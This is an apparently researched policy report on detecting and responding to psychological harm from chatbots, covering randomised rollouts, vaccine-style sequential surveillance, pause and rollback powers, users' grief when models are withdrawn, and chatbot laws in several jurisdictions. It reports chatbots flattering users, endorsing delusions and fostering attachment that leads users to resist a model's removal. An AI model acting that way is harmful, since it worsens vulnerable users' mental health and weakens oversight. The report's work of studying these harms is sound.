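Short surveys would measure some of what happens between a flag and a hospital admission. About 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference in loneliness as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. The monitor would need to check whether one group was answering less often, and to count the people who got much worse as well as compare the groups' averages.

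Most A/B tests are also too short for harms that build up slowly. Morrin and colleagues found a median of 12 months of chatbot use among the 64 accounts collected by the Human Line Project that included the length of use. A company could keep a random 1 percent of its users on the old model for six months after a release. For ChatGPT, that would be about nine million people, enough to detect a doubling of the rare deaths in the example if the monitor could learn of them.

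### When everyone has the new model

Often there will be no comparison group still using the old model, because the company has already moved everyone to the new one or has to retire the old one. Vaccine safety officials face the same problem when nearly every child gets a vaccine. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with several large healthcare organisations, has used weekly data to watch for harm from new vaccines.

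Analysts first estimate how many cases of a problem they would expect among vaccinated people if the vaccine were harmless. They can take the number from earlier years or from people who received a different vaccine. Each week they compare the expected total with the actual one, using a sequential test, which is a test designed for repeated looks. In one common version, they calculate a score whenever the actual count, c, is higher than the expected count, e:

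score = c × ln(c / e) − (c − e)

Suppose a chatbot monitor tracked hospital admissions for mania among users who had agreed to share their records. By the eighth week after a release, it expected 10 admissions and saw 20. The score would be 20 × ln(20/10) − 10, or 3.9, where ln is the natural logarithm. With 14 admissions, the score would be only 0.7. If the monitor had set its threshold at 3.5, 20 admissions would be a signal and 14 would not.

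Analysts set the threshold so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole surveillance period stays at, say, 5 percent. This requires the period to have an end, but surveillance of chatbots has no natural end point. The monitor could start a new period with each major model, or set the threshold according to how many false alarms a year it is willing to investigate.

The Datalink's best-known success concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. A quick test of its data showed an unexpectedly high number of fever-related seizures in toddlers, and in early 2008 CDC's advisers stopped preferring the combined vaccine to separate injections. In 2010 Klein and colleagues confirmed the risk in *Pediatrics* by comparing toddlers who received the combined vaccine with others who received the same protection in two injections. They reported that the combined vaccine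 caused about one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses.

Many other signals from such systems turn out to be false, sometimes because the expected number was wrong. This error would be more common with chatbots. Vaccine analysts know the date of each dose and can see diagnoses in the medical records. A chatbot monitor that relied on flags would have to predict how many to expect, when user growth, exams, holidays and news stories about AI delusions could all change the number.

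If flags had been steady for months and then jumped in the week when users moved to a new model, the timing would be some evidence that the model caused the jump. The company could make this evidence much stronger by releasing the model in different countries on different, randomly chosen dates. If flags then jumped in each country after its own release date, the news or the season would be unlikely to explain the pattern.

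### Testing on people who don't know

The researchers in these trials asked for consent. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion paper to the OpenAI and MIT trial, that they obtained explicit, informed consent to analyse individuals' data. In ordinary A/B tests, companies generally rely on their terms of service, and most users never learn that they were in a test.

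Experimenting on users can provoke a public backlash, as it did for Facebook. For a week in January 2012, the company hid some positive or negative posts from the feeds of 689,003 users to see whether their mood would change. The effect was tiny. When the results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014, many people were furious that Facebook had tried to make some users sadder without asking them, and the journal published an expression of concern.

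However, there is a good argument for randomised tests, because a company that gives everyone a new model at once is also experimenting on them, but learns less without a control group. In 2019 Meyer and colleagues reported in the same journal that people often objected more to a randomised test of two policies than to imposing either policy on everybody. If people felt the same way about chatbots, companies would have a reason to release updates to everyone without measuring the harm.

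How much consent a test needs should depend on its purpose. If a company honestly expects its new model to be at least as safe as the old one and would release it with or without the test, choosing at random who gets it first adds no risk. In that case, a clear notice, an easy way to opt out and approval from an ethics committee should be enough. If the company asked every user for explicit consent, only volunteers would take part, and they might be quite unlike the people most at risk.

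Some tests deliberately make a chatbot more flattering or clingy. Researchers should run these only with adults who have agreed to take part, and should watch participants closely, as Kirk and colleagues did. They should also exclude people with a history of psychosis, even though this means learning less about them.

Users who stay on the old model also need protection. If the new one were much safer, continuing the comparison would leave millions of people with a worse chatbot. The monitor should therefore set a boundary for benefit too, and recommend that everyone get the new model once the results cross it.

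## Power to pause, roll back or restrict a chatbot

Once the results cross a boundary, the monitor has to recommend action. Switching a chatbot off for everyone is rarely the best option, and companies have already tried several milder measures.

### From warnings to withdrawal

The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most drastic. The system prompt is the set of instructions a company gives its model before every conversation.

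| Action | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025 | People in a crisis may ignore a warning |
| Change the system prompt | OpenAI tried to make GPT-4o less flattering in April 2025 | Quick changes can have untested side effects |
| Switch off a feature | Replika, a companion chatbot, ended erotic role-play in February 2023 | Users lose something they may have paid for |
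| Limit use by minors | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 | Minors can lie about their age |
| Halt a release | OpenAI postponed adult mode | Users wait longer for improvements |
| Roll back | OpenAI returned users to an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 | The earlier version may have the same fault |
| Withdraw | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 | Attached users grieve, and some lose a tool they work with |

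A company can also limit its intervention to the conversations that worry it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. This leaves most people's chats alone, but it depends on software recognising which conversations need it.

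Character.AI restricted minors' use of its chatbots in steps. In October 2024, on the day a bereaved family sued, it announced changes to stop minors having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It later limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended such chat for them on 25 November 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this affected about 10 percent of the app's 20 million users. Teenagers could still use the app to make videos and stories, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

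Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company also launched a new system for checking ages. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, describes how easily they could sign up with a false age. A monitor that recommended an age limit would need to check afterwards how many minors were still getting past it.

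A company can also withdraw a model only partially. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, developers could still use it through the company's API. There is no well-known case of a company stopping a staged rollout because the first users were suffering psychological harm, perhaps because few companies have looked for such harm.

### Precedents from medicines and consumer products

Medicines regulators often restrict a product before removing it. In the European Union, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee reviews the safety of medicines already on sale. Its members include national experts and representatives of patients and health professionals. The committee can only make recommendations, but in the most serious cases the European Commission then makes a decision that binds companies.

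In 2013 EU regulators told doctors to stop giving critically ill patients hydroxyethyl starch, a drip fluid for people who have lost blood, because it could damage their kidneys and raise the risk of death. In 2018 the committee recommended suspending it, but regulators kept it available to hospitals whose staff had completed special training. Later research showed that doctors were still giving it to patients who should not have received it. The committee again recommended suspension, which the Commission ordered in May 2022. Restrictions on a chatbot could fail in the same way if nobody checked that they were working.

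In the United States, the FDA can require a safety programme as a condition of selling a risky drug. The programme may require doctors to register, or patients to have regular blood tests. The bowel drug Lotronex shows why this option is useful. Its maker withdrew it in November 2000 after serious complications and some deaths. Many patients wrote to the FDA asking for it back. In 2002 the agency allowed it to return for a narrower group of patients, with doctors and patients signing an agreement about the risks.

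A company can delay the withdrawal of its drug for years. In October 2020 FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, because a large trial had failed to show that it worked. The company asked for a hearing, and the FDA did not order it off the market until April 2023. The US health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard, as happened with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977, but this is very rare.

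Public warnings can work much faster. On 17 April 2021, after one child had died, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told owners of Peloton's Tread+ treadmill to stop using it if they had small children or pets. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, but recalled the treadmill 18 days later. A chatbot monitor whose only power was to publish might therefore achieve a good deal, as long as customers could understand the danger and the company cared what they thought.

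A company can sometimes recall a product by updating its software, without customers having to return it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to improve the safeguards on its driver-assistance system, and updated most of them this way. Four months later the road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the update had worked. An AI company can replace its model just as easily, so the monitor's harder job would be to find out whether the replacement was safer.

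### Two proposals for AI products

*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, June 2026) proposes a framework for chatbots that give people continuing advice about their own health. Users, carers and clinicians would have a standard way to report adverse events. After a critical event, the company would end the affected session, disable the faulty feature or, if the whole system was dangerous, suspend the app everywhere. Liu and Liu add that the company should never lock users out without giving them another route to crisis support.

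They illustrate this with an imaginary app that offers mood tracking and advice on coping and sleep to more than a million people aged 13 to 25. A critical event would start the crisis protocol immediately. The company would suspend the feature involved within 24 hours if technically feasible, and tell the regulator within 72 hours if the law required it. An independent safety board would then look for the cause. The company would keep a log of every change to the app so staff could trace a fault to a particular release and roll that release back.

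These deadlines are useful, but how well they work depends largely on what counts as a critical event. At a background rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a million users would include nearly two suicides a week unrelated to the app, and an app that suspended a feature after each one would rarely be fully working. The definition should require some sign that the app contributed, or that deaths were more common than expected.

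Liu and Liu call their graduated response conceptual, meaning nobody has tested it in practice, and they treat securely funded independent boards as a long-term aspiration. They also say general-purpose chatbots would need a separate analysis, because a company would have to scan all sorts of conversations to find the ones about health.

Georgetown Law (2025) published a blunter proposal by three former US consumer protection officials. Their first measure is to recall a chatbot if the company can't curb dangerous sycophancy. They also want companies to notify users who received harmful replies, give them specific examples, and publish a timeline of their response to each incident. For instance, a company might commit to responding to high-risk replies within 24 hours.

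They don't say how much harm should trigger a recall, but suggest asking companies what thresholds they have used and how long they took to suspend a product after finding a fault. Those are good questions, but a company with a poor record could answer them by setting its threshold very high. Someone other than the company should agree to the threshold before release.

Direct notices would need careful wording. A message telling someone that the chatbot had fed their delusions might convince them that the company was part of a conspiracy. Clinicians should test such messages with people who have recovered from delusions.

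### Who could hold the power

A safety board in a drug trial can only advise, but the sponsor usually has strong reasons to follow its advice. An AI company may have fewer, so it is worth deciding in advance what happens if the company rejects a monitoring board's advice.

| Who decides | If the company refuses | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| The company, after advice | Nothing, unless somebody makes the advice public | OpenAI's well-being council |
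| The company, which must comply or explain | It has to give written reasons by a deadline | Coroners' reports in England and Wales |
| A committee of directors | The directors can overrule the managers | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
| The monitor, under a contract | The monitor can go to an arbitrator or a court | Meta's Oversight Board, for individual posts |
| A regulator | It can fine the company or go to court | Italy's data protection authority |

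A duty to comply or explain leaves the decision with the company but makes it hard for the company not to respond. In October 2022, after the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a lot of self-harm material online, a British coroner wrote to Meta, Pinterest and other companies. They had 56 days to say what they would do or why they would do nothing, but the coroner could not make them change anything. For a chatbot that is harming people now, 56 days is far too long, and 48 hours would be more sensible. The monitor should also be able to publish a reply to the company's explanation, since a company can satisfy the duty with a vague statement that it takes safety seriously.

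The directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order managers to halt a release, and the California Attorney General could go to court if managers ignored the order. But the committee might reject a monitor's recommendation or decide that psychological harm was not part of its job. The monitor would then have no one to appeal to inside the company.

The company could sign a contract that gives the monitor a limited power to order a pause. A lawsuit to enforce a pause might take months, so the contract should name an arbitrator who can rule within a week and should keep the pause in force until then. The company could still decline to renew the contract. A monitor with this power would share the blame for a bad decision, which might make it too cautious.

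A regulator can threaten much larger penalties, but the company may comply crudely. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. It gave the company 20 days to meet its requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Replika strengthened its age checks but also removed erotic role-play for adults everywhere. A monitor should therefore specify what it wants changed and for whom.

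Who should hold these powers probably depends on the action. A monitor could reasonably have binding power to pause an unfinished rollout, because most users would lose nothing they already had. If the monitor recommends changing a feature that people are using, the company should probably have to comply or explain why it won't. A monitor made up of a few psychiatrists and statisticians should not be able to withdraw a product used by 900 million people, so that decision should stay with the company or a regulator.

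### How users react to losing a chatbot

In February, Replika companions that had flirted with users in January began answering the same messages with "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the change with 9,721 from after it. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141 a day. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13 percent of the posts) to 63 (0.65 percent). Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March the company restored the feature for people who had signed up before February.

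Many people had also become attached to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After an outcry, the company restored it for paying customers within days of removing it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from those days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai also found that users' rights were more likely to come up in posts about losing the freedom to choose a model.

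OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated this at 100,000 people, which may be too low because ChatGPT has some 900 million weekly users. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reported that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband.

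Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, and activity peaked around the February retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an emotional bond and 28 percent said no other model was an adequate replacement.

*China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a new Chinese rule forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to pull their companion apps in July 2026. The policy banned AI services "that lead to emotional dependence", according to *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (Sixth Tone, 2026). One user, Li Linlin, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend (ABC News, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, 2026).

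This is strong evidence that withdrawing a chatbot distresses some people, but weak evidence of how many. The posts Wu studied came from only 6,270 accounts, and people who weren't upset had no reason to use the hashtag. Wu, Lai, and De Freitas and colleagues did not measure hospital admissions or suicides. A monitor should plan for a possible rise in both and keep watching users after a withdrawal.

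The protests also don't show that GPT-4o was good for the people who wanted it back. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. This argument doesn't justify ignoring every complaint, since some people had simply lost a tool they used for work.

Companies can reduce the distress an update causes by letting users return to the old version. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those who imagined that it had made their companion cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, or 39 if they could return to the old version. Those who imagined that their companion had not changed scored 8, or 16 if they could return, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change. Participants were reacting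 to an imagined event, and offering the old version does not help when that version is the dangerous one.

Advance notice is easier to offer. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers and found that knowing a companion was artificial did not prevent grief. The paper cites research recommending notice, help with the transition and a way for users to take their chat histories with them. But users remain exposed to a harmful model during the notice period. A monitor could recommend immediate protection for minors and for users whose chats show signs of delusion, and a few weeks' notice for everyone else.

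Character.AI limited teenagers' hours before cutting off their access, and consulted experts in teenage online safety. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, still feared that some teenagers might harm themselves and asked the state to issue a public warning, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*.

### Lost help, false alarms and riskier alternatives

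Some users lose real help when a company restricts a chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) warns that chatbots can amplify false beliefs, but it also cites users who reported fewer suicidal thoughts. In TechRadar's *‘No wonder people are turning to it’*, a therapist argues that banning AI companions could make loneliness worse.

Suppose an app seriously harmed 50 of its million users but kept 200 others from harming themselves. Withdrawing it would probably do more harm than good, but the monitor would hear mostly from the 50. This is a good reason to measure benefits too, and to prefer the narrowest action that removes the harm. If the harm came from romantic role-play late at night, the company could switch that off and keep the rest of the app running.

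A false alarm might also lose a company customers, and after three needless pauses its engineers would stop taking the monitor seriously. But if each staged rollout had a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, a company that ran ten a year could expect to pause only about one harmless release, which seems acceptable.

The objection that people will move to something more dangerous is harder to answer. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with AI, describes users recommending looser platforms to one another after companies tightened their rules. Some left a platform without giving up AI intimacy. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some GPT-4o users tried to build their own versions through OpenAI's interface for developers. Others could download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run it at home, where no company could warn them or roll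 the model back.

In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the coding site GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing such blocks rose. Programmers are unusually good at getting around blocks, and many other people would not bother.

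Most people also stay with whatever a company gives them. By January 2026 hardly any ChatGPT users were choosing GPT-4o, though partly because only paying customers could. A safer default can therefore protect a lot of people even if the most attached users leave. The monitor should survey people who leave about where they went. If most of those with signs of delusion have moved to a worse chatbot, the monitor should recommend a milder restriction.

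### An illustration from signal to decision

In an invented example, a company gives a million randomly chosen users a version of its chatbot with a longer memory, while another million keep the old version. It has agreed with the monitor to check the results every week for five weeks, using Pocock's threshold. After the first week, its software has flagged 840 users of the new version and 700 of the old one for signs of psychosis or mania, a large enough difference to count as a signal.

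| Deadline | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 9 a.m. | The monitor's analyst | Reports the signal to the monitor and the company |
| Day 1, 5 p.m. | The company | Stops giving the longer memory to anyone new, as its contract requires |
| Day 3, 5 p.m. | The monitor's clinicians | Finish reading 200 flagged users' conversations from each group |
| Day 4, noon | The monitor | Sends its recommendation to the company and a committee of its directors |
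| Day 6, noon | The company | Complies or publishes its reasons for refusing |
| Day 13, noon | An arbitrator | Rules on any dispute |
| Day 30 | The monitor | Publishes a report without private details |

The clinicians confirm 80 of the 200 cases in each group. If 40 percent of all the flags are real, the longer memory has added about 56 cases per million users in a week. Among 900 million users, that would be about 50,000 people. But with samples of 200, each group's 40 percent rate could easily be off by seven percentage points, so the check can rule out a badly broken classifier but can't confirm the size of the rise.

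The company reasonably suggests that people may be no more ill than before, and may be talking more openly about their troubles because the chatbot now remembers them. The clinicians therefore look at how the chatbot replied. It endorsed a delusion in 30 of the 80 confirmed cases with the longer memory and in 12 of the 80 without it, a difference that greater openness would not easily explain.

On day 4 the monitor recommends switching off the longer memory for the million users who have it. The company would keep the stored notes for 60 days so it could restore them if the alarm proved false. It would also tell users about the change in plain language and include a crisis line.

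If the company refuses, it must publish its reasons by noon on day 6. The monitor can then publish a reply and take the dispute to the arbitrator, and the rollout stays paused until the arbitrator rules. The million users would keep the longer memory during that week, so the contract should let the arbitrator switch that memory off sooner if someone appears to be in immediate danger.

If the chatbot had endorsed delusions equally often in both groups, the monitor might have recommended a milder response. The company could have left the longer memory on for the first million users and kept the rollout paused for two more weekly checks, while clinicians phoned flagged users who had agreed to a call to check on them.

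## What current law requires and where a monitor could fit

A contract with a monitor binds only the AI companies that sign it. Laws can also bind companies that refuse, and several governments now regulate how chatbots respond to people in distress. None of the laws in the table creates anything like a safety board, but some leave room for one.

| Law or agency | What companies must report | Who receives it | Does anyone independent see data on harm? | Who can order a halt? |
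|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals, and safety protocols (from July 2027) | Office of Suicide Prevention | No | A court |
| California, Adam's Law | Summaries of audits (first due by 2029) | Attorney General | An auditor sees compliance documents | A court |
| New York's companion law | Nothing routine | Nobody | No | A court |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Whatever it demands in an inquiry | The commission | No | The commission or a court, after a legal case |
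| US medical device rules | Deaths and serious injuries, for products that count as devices | FDA | FDA's own reviewers | FDA |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, for the most powerful models | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Experts, if the European Commission appoints them | The European Commission |
| UK Online Safety Act | Whatever Ofcom demands, for services the act covers | Ofcom, the communications regulator | An expert, if Ofcom appoints one | A court, at Ofcom's request |
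| China's chatbot rules | Security assessments | Regulators | No | Regulators |

### California

SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. In *Adam's Law* (2026), Eichen and Leong expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites analysts who worry that the exceptions could let mainstream companies avoid the law.

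The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* law (2025) requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from these reports.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because the reports won't include user numbers or the classifiers' error rates. An earlier draft of the law also required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and to undergo regular outside audits, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law requires neither.

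Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, brought back audits. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law. It takes effect in January 2027, but most of its duties start that July, and nearly all of them concern users under 18.

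Companies that admit minors will have to assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must also hire an independent auditor by January 2029 and every two years after that. Under the statute (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026), California's Attorney General automatically gets only a summary of the auditor's report. The office can ask for the full report "for cause", and must then keep it confidential. *A Victory for Children*, a California Senate press release from the bill's authors, says more broadly that the findings will go to the Attorney General.

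Earlier drafts would have sent full audit reports to the Attorney General, who would have published an annual report on them. The annual report would have let the public compare companies. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) warned that the arrangement would bring "major costs annually".

The auditor checks whether a company follows the law. It can see the documents it needs for that, though the company may forbid it to copy them. The auditor does not have to find out how many children were harmed, so a company with every policy in place could pass the audit even while more of its users were being hospitalized.

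Adam's Law has two versions of its audit rules, and which one applies depends on a separate bill about AI auditors. If that bill does not take effect by January 2027, Adam's Law applies its own independence rules, under which the auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the audit's result. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed legislation on independent audits by mid-September, so the other version may well apply.

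If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent if it can and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. It does not have to tell the state. The Attorney General might learn of the death from the family, through a public complaints system that the office must set up by January 2028.

The definition of harm may also leave some children out. It covers severe psychological harm that is foreseeable "to a reasonable child". A company could argue that the definition excludes a delusion in a teenager with early signs of psychosis, although this is the sort of user a monitor should worry about most.

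Only a court can halt a chatbot under Adam's Law. The Attorney General can seek an injunction, and so can a family whose child has suffered actual harm from certain violations. Public prosecutors can also seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation. The closest thing to an automatic pause applies after the first audit. If a company's own assessment finds that a planned change increases the risk to children, an auditor must examine the chatbot before the company releases the change. This gives a company that wants to avoid the delay a reason to find no increase.

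A monitor could begin with the complaints that the Attorney General's office will receive about any companion chatbot in the state. The office could hire psychiatrists and statisticians to look for signals of psychological harm in them.

### Other states and Congress

New York's law took effect in November 2025, shortly before California's. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, and must remind users that they are talking to software. The state's Attorney General can ask a court to stop violations and impose fines. The law does not require companies to routinely report what they detect.

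Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, according to JCOTS, and several borrowed from SB 243. The Georgia General Assembly, for example, passed a bill that requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and gives enforcement to the state's Attorney General. Such laws may be hard to enforce because attorneys general are often short-staffed and no technical agency exists to define vague phrases like "reasonable efforts."

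Many of these laws focus on minors, partly because a presidential order of December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI heavily but exempted child safety. Yet the median age in the 185 accounts from the Human Line Project was 35, and Sophie Rottenberg was 29, so laws for children would not have helped most of these people even if perfectly enforced.

Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026. The four main proposals would do little for monitoring:

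| Bill | Main provisions on chatbots | Progress by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bars minors from AI companions and requires age checks | Introduced |
| CHATBOT Act | Bars advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence | Introduced |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Requires crisis policies and break reminders for minors, and a four-year study of their mental health | Introduced |
| KIDS Act | Requires crisis resources and break reminders for minors | Passed by the House |

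The study proposed in the SAFE BOTs Act could be valuable because it would follow young people over time instead of questioning them once. But by the time it finished, companies would probably have replaced all the models that were in use when it began. The bill would also stop states from making their own laws on the same matters.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, can demand information that companies would not otherwise publish. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies, including Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI. It asked what they had done to evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions and to limit harm to children and teenagers.

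A year later the FTC went further by subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency confirmed the subpoenas in October 2026, according to CBS News, and had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

These inquiries could reveal much about what companies knew, but they cover past conduct. The FTC does not receive new figures each time a company changes its model, and it must generally keep trade secrets confidential.

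A settlement could provide more permanent monitoring. In 2019 Facebook agreed to an FTC order that required an independent, FTC-approved assessor to examine its privacy programme every two years. A similar order could require an AI company to pay for a monitor of psychological harm. The order would need to specify what data the monitor received. Under an earlier FTC settlement, Facebook's outside assessor judged its privacy controls effective for a period in which Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, held data on tens of millions of users.

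### The medical device boundary

The FDA has much stronger powers over medical devices, which can include software. A device's maker must usually tell the agency within 30 days of learning that the product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. If a device is likely to cause serious harm, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it and then to recall it.

These powers depend on what the maker intends the product to do. Software intended to diagnose or treat an illness can be a medical device, and the FDA decides largely from the company's own claims and advertising. A general assistant therefore usually falls outside the rules.

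In November 2026, GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* that the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies have advertised that their products qualify for faster FDA review, but qualifying does not guarantee approval. In July the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but the app does not use conversational AI (Moen, 2026, *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*).

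In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about mental health chatbots, using a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression. One question was what the maker should monitor once patients were using it. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in patient care and requested comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). Neither the committee questions nor the discussion paper created a reporting requirement.

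This boundary gives companies an incentive to disclaim any medical purpose, because a company that tests its chatbot as a treatment and says so takes on reporting duties. A company that disclaims such a purpose avoids those duties even if millions of people use its product as a therapist. European rules create a similar problem for researchers. Psychiatric patients can use a chatbot at home without anyone's permission, but Goutbeek (2026) points out in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that researchers studying its clinical effects on those patients would have to treat it as a medical device and get the required approvals.

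The duty to report deaths and serious injuries under the device rules could be extended to any chatbot that many people use for emotional support, whatever its maker says it is for. That would make more sense than classifying every general chatbot as a device, which would close the gap but also put homework help and recipe suggestions through medical review.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

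Under the act, a serious incident includes a death, or serious harm to a person's health, that an AI system caused directly or indirectly. The act's definition does not mention mental health, but the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply, includes it. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, should submit an initial report within 10 days of learning of a death, and within 15 days for other serious harm to physical or mental health.

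On paper, this duty is the closest any of these laws comes to how drug companies report side effects, but it depends on what a company learns and which harms it attributes to its model. If OpenAI never finds out that a user was hospitalized with mania, it has nothing to report. The duty also applies only to models above a computing-power threshold, and Goutbeek notes that people became intensely attached to older and weaker models.

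Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have a separate duty to report incidents. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay matters little for companion chatbots, which Goutbeek says are not in any high-risk category.

The act also bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm. Goutbeek doubts the ban will help much with a chatbot that slowly makes someone dependent through flattery, because the user knows about the conversation and the company can say the behaviour emerged unintentionally from training.

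The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the company if it refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and a scientific panel can alert it to risks. A psychiatrist or an epidemiologist could be useful in either role. But these evaluations examine the model, and the experts would have no automatic right to learn what had happened to its users. It is also unclear whether researcher access under the Digital Services Act covers private chats.

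### Safety ratings for AI companions

Goutbeek proposes an independent body that would test AI companions and publish ratings, as Euro NCAP has done for new cars since 1997. Euro NCAP crashes cars under tougher conditions than the law requires and awards up to five stars. Governments, motoring organisations, consumer groups and insurers sit on its board. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but when the Rover 100 got one star in 1997, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it.

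The star ratings also seem to reflect safety in real crashes, where the proportion of serious injuries was 23 percent lower in five-star cars than in two-star ones. The design may not explain all of that difference, because careful drivers may be more likely to buy safe cars.

For chatbots, the testers would look for flattery, poor responses to a crisis, safeguards that weaken over a long conversation, and attempts to make users feel guilty for leaving. They could repeat the tests in different languages, since a model trained mostly on English may be less safe in Estonian. Goutbeek wants the EU to include the scheme in the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission planned to propose in late 2026.

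Parents would probably find such ratings useful, and producing them would not require access to private conversations. However, a company can change its chatbot the week after a test, while a car stays much the same. Companies could also train their models to do well on the test. And although buyers dislike a car that crumples, Ibrahim and colleagues found that many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot.

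A rating is therefore a poor substitute for a monitor, but each could help improve the other. If a monitor found more hospital admissions among users of a five-star chatbot, it could show the testers that they were measuring the wrong things.

### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Online Safety Act was written mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom, which enforces it, has said the act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, but a private conversation with a chatbot can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. Encouraging suicide is illegal in Britain, so the change could help with some of the worst replies, but agreeing with someone's delusion is not illegal.

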